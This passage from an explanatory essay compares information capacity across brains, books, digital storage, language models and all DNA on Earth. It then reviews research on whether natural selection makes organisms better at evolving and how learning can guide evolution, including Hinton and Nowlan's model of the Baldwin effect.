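Retrieval also reduces the usable capacity. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that the simple upper bounds assume an ideal observer who can read every synapse directly. The brain has to recover memories through the firing of its cells. In the Hopfield network, a standard mathematical model of memory, this constraint leaves about 0.14 bits per connection. For 100 trillion synapses that would be under 2 terabytes, still several hundred times what Zheng and Meister think a person could ever learn. The memory researcher Paul Reber compared the brain to a music player with unlimited storage,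 whose owner still has to buy and upload the songs.

### Libraries

The economic historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimated Western Europe's production of books from the sixth to the eighteenth century. For manuscripts, they started from surviving copies and corrected for losses. For printed books, they multiplied the number of editions by an average print run. Some of their results, published in 2009, are:

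- 11th century: about 210,000 manuscripts
- 15th century: about 5 million manuscripts
- 1454–1500: about 13 million printed books
- 1501–1550: about 79 million printed books
- 1751–1800: about 630 million printed books

By these figures, the printing press greatly increased output but did not much change its long-term growth rate. Manuscript production grew by about 0.8 percent a year between the 11th and 15th centuries, and printed production grew at about the same rate between the early 16th and late 18th.

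Sagan's standard book takes up about 0.7 megabytes. At that size, all the manuscripts of the 15th century would take up about 3.4 terabytes. Printing presses produced about 1.7 billion books up to 1800, or 1.2 petabytes, but most of these were copies of one another. If the average print run was 1,000, the distinct editions would fit into a little over one terabyte, and counting each work only once would reduce that further.

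### Digital media

*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) is the most careful census of modern storage. It covers 60 technologies, from paper and vinyl records to hard disks and servers, and uses more than 1,100 sources. To estimate storage capacity, Hilbert and López multiplied the number of devices by what each could hold, then adjusted for compression so that the same film counts equally whether it is on tape or in a compact digital file.

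Initial estimates, published in 2011, put the world's storage at 290 exabytes (2.9 × 10^20 bytes) in 2007. Storage had grown by 23 percent a year since 1986, and general-purpose computing power by 58 percent. In the revised estimates, which are slightly higher, storage grew from 2.6 exabytes in 1986 to 309 in 2007, or about 25 percent a year, and computing power grew by about 61 percent a year. Paper held only about 1 percent of all stored information by 2000. The world economy grew by about 6 percent a year from 1986 to 2007.

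More recent totals come mainly from market research firms. IDC put installed storage capacity at 6.7 zettabytes in 2020 and forecast growth of 19 percent a year, which implies about 16 zettabytes in 2025. Unlike Hilbert and López, IDC doesn't adjust for compression, so the two series are only roughly comparable. Together, they suggest average growth of about 25 percent a year from 2007 to 2025, the same as in the two decades before. That is exponential growth, with no sign of the rising growth rate that Kurzweil's law requires.

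### Neural networks

An artificial neural network stores what it learns in parameters, adjustable numbers that play roughly the same role as synapse strengths. Researchers can measure its capacity far more directly than a brain's because they control everything it learns.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random, so they knew exactly how many bits the facts contained. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when trained on each fact 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, which Allen-Zhu and Li think is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

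In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) instead used random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorise them. They increased the amount of data until the models could store no more, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised this limit only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

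Later measurements are lower. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8. The differences probably reflect the kind of data and the training as much as the networks. The second paper describes its figures as what the models achieved, not as an upper limit. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) stresses how much the measured capacity depends on the number of times a model sees each fact. The studies agree more closely that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

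A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, among the largest that anyone can download, could hold 400 to 720 gigabytes if each parameter stores 2 to 3.6 bits. That is at least 80 times what Zheng and Meister think a human brain ever needs to represent, but only about one percent of what the brain's synapses could hold in principle.

### When will digital storage match all the DNA on Earth?

Gillings and colleagues projected in 2016 that digital storage would equal the information in all the world's DNA in about 110 years. They took their figure for DNA from Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell's *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (2015), which multiplied the estimated number of cells in each group of organisms by the average genome size. Bacteria and other cells without a nucleus, for example, were estimated at 5 × 10^30 cells with 3.2 million letter pairs each. The total was 5.3 × 10^37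 pairs, or about 1.3 × 10^37 bytes, with plants contributing two-thirds. Rough checks based on the DNA in soil and water and on the carbon in living things gave similar totals.

Gillings and colleagues started from 5 × 10^21 bytes of digital storage in 2014 and assumed growth of 30 to 38 percent a year. The gap is a factor of 2.65 × 10^15, and the time needed to close it depends heavily on the growth rate:

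| Growth per year | Years from 2014 |
|---|---|
| 38% | 110 |
| 30% | 135 |
| 25% | 159 |
| 23% | 172 |

Their estimate of 110 years is therefore at the fast end of their own range. With IDC's figures of 16 zettabytes in 2025 and 19 percent growth, the wait would be nearly 200 years. Landenmark and colleagues give a margin of about two-thirds in either direction for the amount of DNA, but this moves the date by only a few years.

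The starting figure also looks high. Getting from 309 exabytes in 2007 to 5 zettabytes in 2014 would have required growth of nearly 50 percent a year, well above the rate that Gillings and colleagues assumed for the future. All these calculations assume that growth continues at a constant rate for a century or more, and nobody has good evidence that it will.

A bigger problem is that nearly all of this DNA consists of copies. Landenmark and colleagues count every letter pair as unique information because, they argue, even genetically identical organisms interact with their surroundings in different ways. That may be reasonable for studying ecosystems, but it is misleading for comparing how much distinct information different carriers hold. Counted this way, the DNA in one person's body holds more information than all the world's storage devices held in 2007, even though almost every cell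 repeats the same 0.8 gigabytes.

If we count one genome per species instead, human records may have overtaken DNA decades ago. A trillion species of microbes, which is near the top of published estimates, would need 0.8 exabytes at an average bacterial genome size of 0.8 megabytes. Ten million species of plants, animals and fungi with a billion letters each would add only 0.0025 exabytes. By comparison, a study by Peter Lyman and Hal Varian, cited by Hilbert and López, found that people created 2 to 3 exabytes of new information in 1999 alone. The DNA total leaves out genetic variation within species, which could add a good deal.

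| Store | Capacity, copies included | Unique content | Functional part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human genome | 0.8 gigabytes | close to 0.8 gigabytes | about 63 megabytes |
| One human brain | about 60 terabytes | probably under 5 gigabytes | not measured |
| European printed books, 1454–1800 | 1.2 petabytes | about 1 terabyte | not measured |
| The world's storage media, 2000 | 54 exabytes | 2–3 exabytes created in 1999 | not measured |
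| All DNA on Earth | 1.3 × 10^37 bytes | about 1 exabyte | not measured |

A brain holds at most a few times as much unique information as a genome, even though its capacity is tens of thousands of times larger. Much of the later growth in stored information came from pooling many people's knowledge in media outside the brain.

### Does more capacity mean faster discovery?

More capacity helps when a store is full. A genome at the error threshold cannot add a useful gene without losing something else, and a community without writing can keep only what its members remember. However, neither brains nor bacteria seem to be close to such a limit. Hilbert and López could not determine how much of the world's disk space was in use, but they found that people used at most 6 to 9 percent of the installed power of general-purpose computers.

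Attention is scarcer than storage. The 309 exabytes of storage in 2007 came to about 47 gigabytes per person, and a person taking in 10 bits per second would need nearly 1,200 years to absorb that much. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since most of the bits in a video don't affect what a viewer learns from it. Still, adding more storage doesn't help people find the useful information.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar problem in language models. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge. Marking the useful text, much like naming a reliable source at the top of a page, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 without increasing the models' capacity.

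A large store can also reduce the need to find general rules. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised individual examples until their capacity was full, and only then began to replace them with reusable patterns. Larger models usually perform better than small ones when they have enough data, but extra capacity alone does not make a model find general rules.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that storage capacity and ability can grow separately. Li asked language models 1,400 obscure factual questions that reasoning alone could not answer, such as the founding year of a little-known institution. The number of correct answers depended closely on a model's size. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did not answer measurably more questions correctly than older ones of the same size. Yet other researchers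 have found that models' general capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, so newer models of a given size are much better at solving problems.

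## Can natural selection make organisms better at evolving?

If biological evolution has sped up, extra room in the genome is probably not the reason. Much DNA has no known effect on the organism, and bacteria have far shorter genomes than their copying accuracy would allow. The theory of accelerating change therefore requires that random mutations have become more likely to produce something useful.

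Richard Dawkins argued in "The Evolution of Evolvability" (1989) that natural selection had made organisms better at evolving. *Early usage and meaning of evolvability* cites a 1941 textbook that already used the word. Dawkins came to the subject through a computer program that drew branching stick figures called biomorphs. He presented the program at a 1987 workshop in Los Alamos, which Bullock's *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology* describes as the start of the field of artificial life.

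Each biomorph had nine genes, which were numbers. A fixed drawing rule turned the numbers into a figure, much as embryonic development turns genes into a body. In every generation the program changed the numbers slightly at random and displayed the offspring, and the user chose one to breed from. Dawkins tried other drawing rules, but they kept leading to dead ends. Even his best rule had limits, so he enlarged the set to 16 genes, he recalls in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*. Some of the new genes repeated the figure along the body, like the segments of a centipede, and others reflected it in various planes. He could then breed a much wider range of forms, including flowers and butterflies. He also tried to breed the letters of his own name, and got an almost perfect T and N but never a proper K.

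In an appendix to *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins (1991) applied the idea to real animals. The first segmented animal may have been no better at surviving than its neighbours, but its descendants could vary in the number and form of their segments. He suggested that "a kind of higher-order selection among lineages" had favoured innovations like this one for their long-term effect on evolution.

The biomorphs show that the rule for turning genes into bodies limits what selection can achieve. Martin, Camargo and Louis, in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, later found that random mutations produce some biomorphs many orders of magnitude more often than others, with a strong bias towards simple shapes. But Dawkins wrote the new genes for segmentation and symmetry himself, because he knew these features had succeeded in real animals, so his program is not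 evidence that natural selection would have found them.

### How genes map onto bodies

*Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) argued that evolvability depends mainly on the genotype-phenotype map, the relation between an organism's genes and its traits. Its clearest examples come from computing. In 1959 Richard Friedberg tried to evolve computer programs by randomly altering their code. Nearly every change scrambled what the program did, so there were no improvements to select. In 1992 John Koza had far more success by swapping whole branches of programs, each a meaningful unit. Both men used random variation and selection, but they represented the programs differently.

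Modularity is one property that makes organisms better at evolving. In a modular organism, each gene mostly affects traits that work together and has little effect on the rest of the body. Suppose a mutation improves one organ but also alters nine others, and each alteration has an even chance of being harmless. Only one such mutation in 512 harms none of the nine. If the mutation alters only two other organs, one in four harms neither. The fruit fly's eye is an example of a module. When researchers switched on a single gene, *eyeless*, in a fly's wings, legs and antennae, complete eyes grew there, with working light-sensitive cells.

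Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart collected further examples in 1998, and Gallagher's *Evolvability* (2009) summarises the principles behind them. One is weak linkage, in which a simple signal switches on a complicated process that is ready to run, so evolution can connect the signal to something new without rebuilding the process. Another is exploratory behaviour. Blood vessels and nerves grow out in many directions, and the body keeps the useful connections. A mutation that lengthens a leg therefore doesn't need a matching mutation for every vessel and nerve in it.

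Robustness, the ability to function despite mutations, can speed up evolution even though it hides variation from selection, because hidden mutations can accumulate and turn out to be useful later. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a test of this in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Researchers let mutations build up in the gene for a yellow fluorescent protein, as long as the protein kept working, and then selected for green light. These populations evolved the green colour faster, and to a higher level, than populations without the hidden mutations.

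A spare copy of a gene should help for a similar reason, since one copy can change while the other keeps working. In another experiment from the same review, *E. coli* with two copies of a fluorescent protein gene accumulated more mutations than bacteria with one. But they did not consistently evolve a new colour faster, often because mutations disabled one copy before it could become useful.

### Selection has no foresight

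All these arrangements could speed up evolution, but that doesn't explain how organisms came to have them. Natural selection favours whatever helps individuals survive and reproduce now. A more modular way of building a body may benefit descendants a thousand generations later, but that gives no advantage to the first organism that has it. Before then, it may disappear by chance or because it slightly reduces survival or reproduction.

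Mutations that raise the mutation rate show how evolvability can spread. A bacterium with faulty DNA repair produces more mutants of every kind. In an unfamiliar environment, one of its descendants may be the first to acquire a useful mutation. As the descendants of that cell take over, the faulty repair gene spreads with them. The biologist Andreas Wagner (2022) explains in *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second-order selection* that this success rarely lasts, because once the population has adapted, most new mutations are harmful and selection acts against the faulty gene.

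Sex makes the problem worse because it shuffles genes in every generation. A gene that helps to produce useful mutations soon becomes separated from them and gets no further benefit. Wagner and Altenberg concluded that selection for faster adaptation works only without this shuffling. They considered other ways modularity might evolve in sexual species, for example when selection pushes one trait in a new direction while holding the others steady. In a simulation of this with 200 individuals and 100 genes, the trait became more variable over about 4,000 generations, which was very slow compared with the change in the trait itself.

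The main reply to the foresight objection is lineage selection, or selection among lines of descent. When the environment keeps changing and several lineages live side by side, those that fail to adapt die out and the survivors spread into the space they leave. Over many rounds, this favours lineages that adapt readily. It requires no foresight as long as future challenges resemble past ones, because a lineage that has coped with the same change ten times is likely to cope with it again. Critics answer that such conditions are rare. Individuals reproduce and die much faster than lineages do, so selection among individuals usually overwhelms selection among lineages.

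### Bacteria that had to keep switching

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, created these conditions in the laboratory. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium with two forms that differ by mutation. One makes cellulose and forms a mat at the surface of an unshaken tube, where it can get oxygen. The other makes no cellulose and does well once a mat exists. The experiment forced lineages to switch back and forth between the two:

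1. The researchers started a tube with mat-forming bacteria from a single colony. After six days, they looked for mutants that made no cellulose.
2. They used one colony of these mutants to start a new tube, which had three days to produce mat-formers again.
3. If a lineage failed to produce the required form, they declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage, chosen at random.

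Each tube started from a single colony, so the bacteria had to produce the other form through new mutations each time. The selection experiment lasted three years and included four populations of eight lineages each.

One population died out at the 48th transition. In two others, a DNA repair gene stopped working, and the mutation rate across the genome rose 300-fold and 350-fold. Those bacteria became better at switching because they mutated more everywhere, which also exposed them to more harmful mutations.

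The remaining population went through 80 transitions and evolved a more precise way to switch between forms. Barnett and colleagues identified 548 mutations in 84 genes over its history. Over time the mutations became concentrated in a single gene, which accounted for 306 of the 520 switches. This gene normally prevents the cell from making cellulose, so the cell forms mats when the gene is broken.

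Most of the 306 switches involved a sequence of seven DNA letters, GGTGCCC, near the start of the gene. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the sequence shifts how the rest of the gene is read and disables it. Losing the extra copy makes the gene work again. Repeated sequences are prone to gaining or losing copies because the two strands of DNA can slip and pair up one repeat out of place. With one extra copy, such mutations in this gene were roughly 450 times as frequent as in the ancestor, and with five extra copies, more than 10,000 times. The mutation rate in the rest of the genome did not rise.

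As the repeat became the usual way of switching, extinctions fell from 26 percent to 10 percent per transition. A lineage had about a 5 percent chance of surviving ten transitions in a row at the earlier rate and about a 35 percent chance at the later one.

The gene's history helps answer the foresight objection. Before the repeat took over, the gene had already gone through 24 mutations. Many of them damaged it or compensated for earlier damage. Some compensating mutations increased the gene's transcription, eventually to 30 times the ancestor's level, and heavy transcription makes DNA more error-prone. Each of these mutations succeeded because it gave the cell the right form at the time. They also happened to leave some lineages better able to switch in future, and the replacement of extinct lineages spread that ability. Without replacement, all four populations would have died out early.

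Barnett and colleagues then tested 32 lineages under harsher conditions, cutting the population size by a factor of 30 and requiring a switch every day. The lineages started from a bacterium with one extra copy of the sequence. Those that made the first switch by losing the extra copy all died out at the next one. Those that added copies survived, and after ten switches the lineages had eight extra copies on average.

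This is the best direct evidence so far that selection can favour evolvability. However, the precise switch evolved in only one of the four populations, so the experiment shows that the process is possible but doesn't show that it is common. Barnett and colleagues call their conditions contrived, but argue that disease-causing bacteria face something similar in nature, because the host's immune system attacks them repeatedly and few cells survive to infect the next host. Many of these bacteria do have genes with short repeats that mutate rapidly, and these genes often control features that the immune system can recognise.

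### Evidence without enforced replacement

Woods, Barrick and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment not designed to produce it (*Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, 2011). Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown twelve populations of *E. coli* since 1988 and regularly freezes samples. Woods and colleagues revived four bacteria from an early stage of one population. Two belonged to a lineage that later took over, and two to a lineage that died out. Surprisingly, the eventual losers grew better at that stage than the eventual winners.

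The researchers then reran evolution many times from each of the four. After nearly 900 generations, the descendants of the eventual winners had usually overtaken those of the losers. This was partly because a mutation the losers already carried made a later mutation much less beneficial to them than to the winners. Apparently by luck, the winners could still gain more from later mutations, and selection then favoured them for it. Their advantage applied to the next few steps of adaptation in one constant environment, and doesn't mean that they had a generally better way of producing useful mutations.

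*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2025) used digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. The environment alternated between rewarding and penalising a task. Some populations evolved higher mutation rates, and others evolved programs that a few mutations could convert from one behaviour to the other. The bacterial experiment produced the same two outcomes, but here they came from ordinary competition among programs, without anyone replacing extinct lineages by hand. Digital organisms are much simpler than bacteria and these ones reproduced without sex, so the study leaves open how often the same thing happens in animals and plants.

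### Can evolution learn?

A general speed-up would require evolution to get better at meeting new challenges, whereas preparing for a familiar change is only a kind of memory. In the formal sense, a system learns if its performance improves with experience, and it generalises if it also does better on cases it has not met before. Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that evolution can do both, because past selection shapes development.

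The argument is most precise for networks of genes that switch one another on and off. Let s_i be +1 if selection favours having gene i on and −1 if it favours having it off. Let b_ij be the strength with which gene j influences gene i. If selection favours the same state for both genes, it also favours mutations that increase b_ij, since these help the two genes to agree. If it favours opposite states, it favours mutations that reduce b_ij. On average, therefore,

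change in b_ij ∝ s_i × s_j.

This is the same as Hebb's rule, a standard model of how brains learn associations. Under the rule, connections between nerve cells that are active together grow stronger. Networks that follow it can store several patterns and recover a whole pattern from part of it. In simulations, Watson and colleagues found that evolving gene networks could do this too. A network that had evolved under selection for several body forms could later produce any of them after a few mutations.

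This version of the argument avoids the foresight problem because a mutation that strengthens a useful connection helps its bearer immediately, by making the favoured form develop more reliably. The effect on later evolution follows from that benefit.

*Facilitated Variation*, a 2008 simulation study, tested generalisation with electronic logic circuits and folded RNA molecules. The goals changed from time to time, but each was a new combination of the same smaller goals. Populations that evolved under these conditions became more modular. They also adapted quickly to combinations they had never encountered, and even to goals that included one unfamiliar part. *How evolution learns to generalise* found that evolution can fail as learning systems do, by fitting past cases so closely that it copes badly with new ones. Some remedies from machine learning also worked here, such as adding noise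 to the environment or favouring simpler networks.

In both studies, the new challenges shared a structure with the old ones because the researchers had designed them that way. Learning, too, can generalise only when new cases share a pattern with old ones. Real environments do have some lasting structure. For example, light travels in straight lines, and an animal that moves forwards usually benefits from having its sense organs at the front. But nobody has measured how much of this structure evolution has captured, or whether it captures more over time.

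### The by-product objection

Evolvability could also have increased without selection for it, as the geneticist Michael Lynch argued in *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity* (2007). He wrote that mutation and chance can produce complex genomes and modular gene networks, and that biologists often assume a trait evolved for its benefits without ruling out these simpler causes.

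His argument depends on population size. In a population of N individuals, chance affects a gene's fate more than selection does when the gene's advantage is much smaller than about 1/N. The indirect benefits of a better genotype-phenotype map tend to be tiny. For example, a change that only protects one gene against harmful mutations has an advantage no larger than the rate at which those mutations occur, perhaps one in a million per generation. Selection could act on an advantage that small in a population of a billion bacteria but not in one of 10,000 large animals. By this reasoning, selection for evolvability should be weakest in large, complex organisms, which are the most advanced ones according to the theory of accelerating change.

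Gallagher describes another way evolvability could have arisen as a by-product, drawn from Kirschner and Gerhart's own work. The features that make development flexible also protect it against accidents, such as an injury to the embryo or a change in temperature, so selection for a reliable body could also have produced evolvability.

The experiments do not fully settle the question. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* takes the work of Barnett and colleagues as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product. This is true of the repeat's spread, since lineages with the repeat replaced lineages without it, but the mutations that prepared the gene for it had spread for other reasons.

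An experiment by Andreas Wagner's group showed a similar mixture of causes. The group selected some populations of fluorescent proteins strongly for yellow light, and others weakly or not at all. It then selected all of them for green. The strongly selected populations evolved green fastest. Some of their mutations had made the proteins brighter by helping them fold correctly, and better folding also made the proteins more tolerant of further mutations. This tolerance accounted for over 75 percent of the mutations' benefit for later adaptation. A mutation can therefore spread because of its immediate benefit but have a larger effect on what evolves next.

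It matters little to the theory of accelerating change whether evolvability is an adaptation or a by-product, since either could speed up later evolution, but the difference affects whether to expect a lasting trend. If selection consistently favoured evolvability, there would be steady pressure for it to increase. Without that pressure, evolvability that arose as a by-product could decline whenever the trait that produces it became less useful.

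### From repeated challenges to general acceleration

The bacterial switch is useful mainly for changing between two forms, but it did have one wider benefit. During the six-day periods, 21 percent of the transitions that used the repeat came with another mutation, compared with 6 percent of the other transitions. Some of these mutations were beneficial, and in one lineage a pair of them raised the fitness of the mat-forming type by about 40 percent. Barnett and colleagues think bacteria that switched early had more time to adapt in other ways. Faster adaptation to one challenge can therefore speed up adaptation to others, at least a little.

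But the improvement did not keep leading to further improvement. In the main experiment, every lineage that gained extra copies of the sequence later went back to a single copy. The tubes held so many bacteria that a moderate mutation rate was enough to produce the other form in time, so a higher rate gave little advantage. Higher copy numbers became established only after the researchers made the conditions harsher. Selection for evolvability seems to stop once a lineage adapts quickly enough to survive.

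Lenski's long-running experiment also shows no sign of compounding. His populations kept getting fitter over 50,000 generations, but more and more slowly, even though several had evolved much higher mutation rates. A constant environment is a poor test for acceleration, though, since the most useful mutations tend to come first.

The history of life offers broader but weaker evidence. Gallagher cites a comparison of insects in which groups with more modular bodies had split into more species. That fits the idea that modularity helps evolution, but other differences between the groups could explain it. Having many species also may not mean that a group is highly evolvable. Another study he cites found that beetles, which have more species than any other order of animals, have diversified no faster than other animals and have so many species because they are an old group.

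Some lineages have also become less flexible in particular ways. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, note that almost all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, however long their necks are, while the number varies widely in birds. In mammals, mutations that change the number appear to have harmful effects elsewhere in the body. Pélabon and colleagues also conclude that research on development has so far given limited insight into how developmental processes evolve under natural selection.

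A general speed-up would therefore have to come mostly from rare innovations like segmentation, sex and multicellular bodies, which gave organisms new kinds of variation that were useful in many environments. Dawkins guesses that such innovations happen perhaps once in 100 million years. They could speed up evolution in jumps, but nobody has shown that each one made the next happen sooner. The experiments support the more limited claim that selection can make organisms adapt faster to challenges like those their ancestors faced.

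## Do brains speed up evolution?

The nervous system may be one of these rare innovations. Natural selection tests an instinct by whether the animals that have it leave offspring, so each animal is a single trial and the result takes a generation. An animal with a brain can try several ways of opening a nut in a minute and keep the one that works. Its behaviour therefore adapts far faster, but the theory of accelerating change also requires either that learning speeds up genetic evolution or that what animals learn builds up over generations.

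### Trial and error inside the animal

The American psychologist Donald Campbell saw evolution and learning as the same process at different levels. In 1974 he coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" for the study of knowledge from an evolutionary point of view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*. His framework, as summarised by the Principia Cybernetica Web, starts with "blind variation and selective retention", in which trials arise without foreknowledge of what will work, the bad ones disappear and the good ones remain. What remains can act as a "vicarious selector", an internal substitute for the environment. For example, an animal that dislikes bitter tastes spits out a poisonous leaf before the poison can kill it.

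These selectors form a nested hierarchy, because each is a product of slower trial and error. Natural selection shaped the sense of taste, taste determines which foods an animal learns to look for, and what it learns about foods can guide its plans for finding them. Fast learning therefore depends on standards that evolved slowly. An animal that tried out actions every second but felt no pain or hunger could not tell which ones to repeat.

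Campbell also claimed that blind variation and selective retention underlies "all genuine increases in knowledge" (quoted in *Without Miracles*). *Without Miracles* concedes that such a claim can be worded so that it is true by definition. Christophe Heintz criticises Campbell for assuming that science changes through blind variation and selective retention. But a brain could speed up search even if some of its trials are not blind, so the argument that brains search faster doesn't depend on Campbell's universal claim.

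The philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged minds in a similar hierarchy, which he called the Tower of Generate-and-Test. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, describes four kinds of creature, each a subset of the one before:

- Darwinian creatures are products of mutation and natural selection. The simplest have fixed behaviour.
- Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also try out actions and repeat those that bring a reward.
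- Popperian creatures test actions in their heads first. In the words of the philosopher Karl Popper, this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".
- Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools for thinking that others have made, above all words.

A Skinnerian creature can die of its first mistake, whereas a Popperian creature can avoid some fatal mistakes, but only if its brain already contains a good deal of accurate information about the world. Dennett contrasts such flexible minds with the fixed routines of beavers, which dislike the sound of running water. When an experimenter played a recording of that sound, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

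Dennett called the tower "outrageously oversimplified". He also admitted that he had skimped on explaining how evolution could have got from one kind of creature to the next (Dennett, 2019). The tower therefore classifies ways of searching but gives no reason to expect each one to arrive sooner than the last.

### How learning could guide genes

In 1896 the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin and two other scientists independently proposed that learning could influence genetic evolution. The philosopher David Papineau explains that they wanted a Darwinian process that would mimic the inheritance of learned traits, because biologists had good evidence by then that learning doesn't alter the genes an animal passes on. In this process, now called the Baldwin effect, animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive and leave more offspring. If the behaviour stays useful for many generations,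 selection favours genes that make it easier to learn, until it is partly or wholly innate.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987) built the best-known model of this in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network is useless unless all 20 are set correctly. There are 2^20 combinations, or about a million, and selection cannot approach the correct one step by step because an organism with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none.

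Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three versions. Version 1 sets the connection correctly, version 0 sets it wrongly, and version ? leaves a switch for the organism to set. The simulation began with 1,000 organisms. On average, a quarter of their genes were 1s, a quarter were 0s and half were ?s. Each organism tried random switch settings up to 1,000 times and stopped if it found the right combination. Organisms that succeeded early had more offspring, which inherited a mixture of both parents' genes but not their switch settings.

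Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, give the formula for fitness. If an organism needs g trials, its fitness is

w = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − g) / 1,000.

An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with all 20 connections correct has a fitness of 20. A single 0 makes success impossible. For organisms without any 0s, the formula gives these averages:

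| Switches to set | Possible combinations | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 |

Without learning, every row but the last would have a fitness of 1. With learning, each correct gene that replaces a switch halves the number of combinations to try, so organisms closer to the target have more offspring. Selection can therefore favor each step toward the target.

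Success was still rare at first. Only about three of the first 1,000 organisms would have had no 0s, and most of those had too many switches. The chance that at least one organism succeeded in the first generation was roughly 40 percent. But a successful organism could have many times as many offspring as the rest, so its genes spread quickly. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, reports that the 0s had disappeared by about generation 20, and the remaining genes were about 55 percent 1s and 45 percent ?s. The simulation had produced about 20,000 organisms by then, far fewer than the million possible combinations.

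Hinton and Nowlan explain the surviving switches by weak selection, since an organism with only a few switches learns so fast that it gains little from replacing them. The table shows that this is true of five switches, but 45 percent of 20 genes is nine switches, which gives an average fitness of only about 12. Chance probably also played a part, because the model has no mutation and a gene that lost its correct version early on could never regain it.

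### What the simulation leaves out

Hinton and Nowlan call their example extreme and unrealistic. The target never changes, and the organisms somehow recognise the right combination when they find it. The effect also matters only where partial solutions would otherwise give no advantage. In many real adaptations, each small improvement helps. An eye that only tells light from dark is already useful, and slightly sharper vision is better.

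The numbers were also favourable. An average organism had 1,000 trials to search the 1,024 combinations of its ten switches. Santos and colleagues report that with 30 genes and the same number of trials, even an arbitrarily large population would need more than 1,000 generations.

Santos and colleagues mainly object that evolution can solve the problem without learning. Hinton and Nowlan reported that it never did, and argued that mating would break up a perfect set of genes as soon as one appeared. Santos and colleagues calculated that a perfect organism, with a fitness of 20, mates about 20 times as often as the others, and that about one in 19 of its offspring is perfect too. That is slightly more than one perfect offspring on average, enough for the perfect set to spread. In 100 runs without learning, the perfect set took over the population 14 times within 150 generations.

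Larger populations did better. A population of 100,000 organisms that couldn't learn took 28 generations on average to find the solution, about as long as 1,000 organisms that could. Santos and colleagues conclude that one extra organism helped about as much as ten learning trials. Learning was therefore not essential, but it could still save a lot of time and energy, since raising an animal usually takes far more of both than ten attempts at a task.

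Cooperation can create a slope, as learning does. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation in groups of four, where a group succeeded if, for every gene, at least one member had the correct version. The average number of correct genes rose quickly from 6 to about 16 out of 20, then more slowly. Brains may therefore be only one of several ways to make a hard evolutionary search easier.

Burtsev, Anokhin and Bateson (2024), in *Facilitation of Evolution by Plasticity Scales with Phenotypic Complexity*, simulated a series of adaptations, each built on the previous ones. In one set of runs, every adaptation needed 20 elements and was useless until all were present. Organisms that could learn had a few chances to fill in missing elements during their lives. After 25,000 generations they had about 45 adaptations, compared with about 14 for organisms that couldn't learn. The learners had reached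 14 in 2,458 generations, ten times as fast. For adaptations that needed 40 elements, learning sped up evolution about 40-fold.

In this model, genes gradually take over what organisms once had to learn, which frees the organisms to learn the next adaptation. Learning made evolution faster throughout but didn't make it accelerate, even though this kind of loop could. New adaptations came more slowly as the total grew, because there were more places where a mutation could do damage.

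### When learning slows genetic change

Learning can also protect poor genes. If every animal in a population can learn to avoid a poisonous plant, those born with an aversion to it have little advantage, so selection does little to spread the aversion. Biologists call this the hiding effect. Theoretical studies disagree about which effect to expect, according to the review *How adaptive learning affects evolution* (2012).

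Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2006), in *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, offer a rule that accounts for both results. Let f(x) be an animal's fitness without learning, where a higher x means better genes, and let f_l(x) be its fitness with learning. Learning speeds up evolution if the ratio

g(x) = f_l(x) / f(x)

rises with x, and slows it down if the ratio falls.

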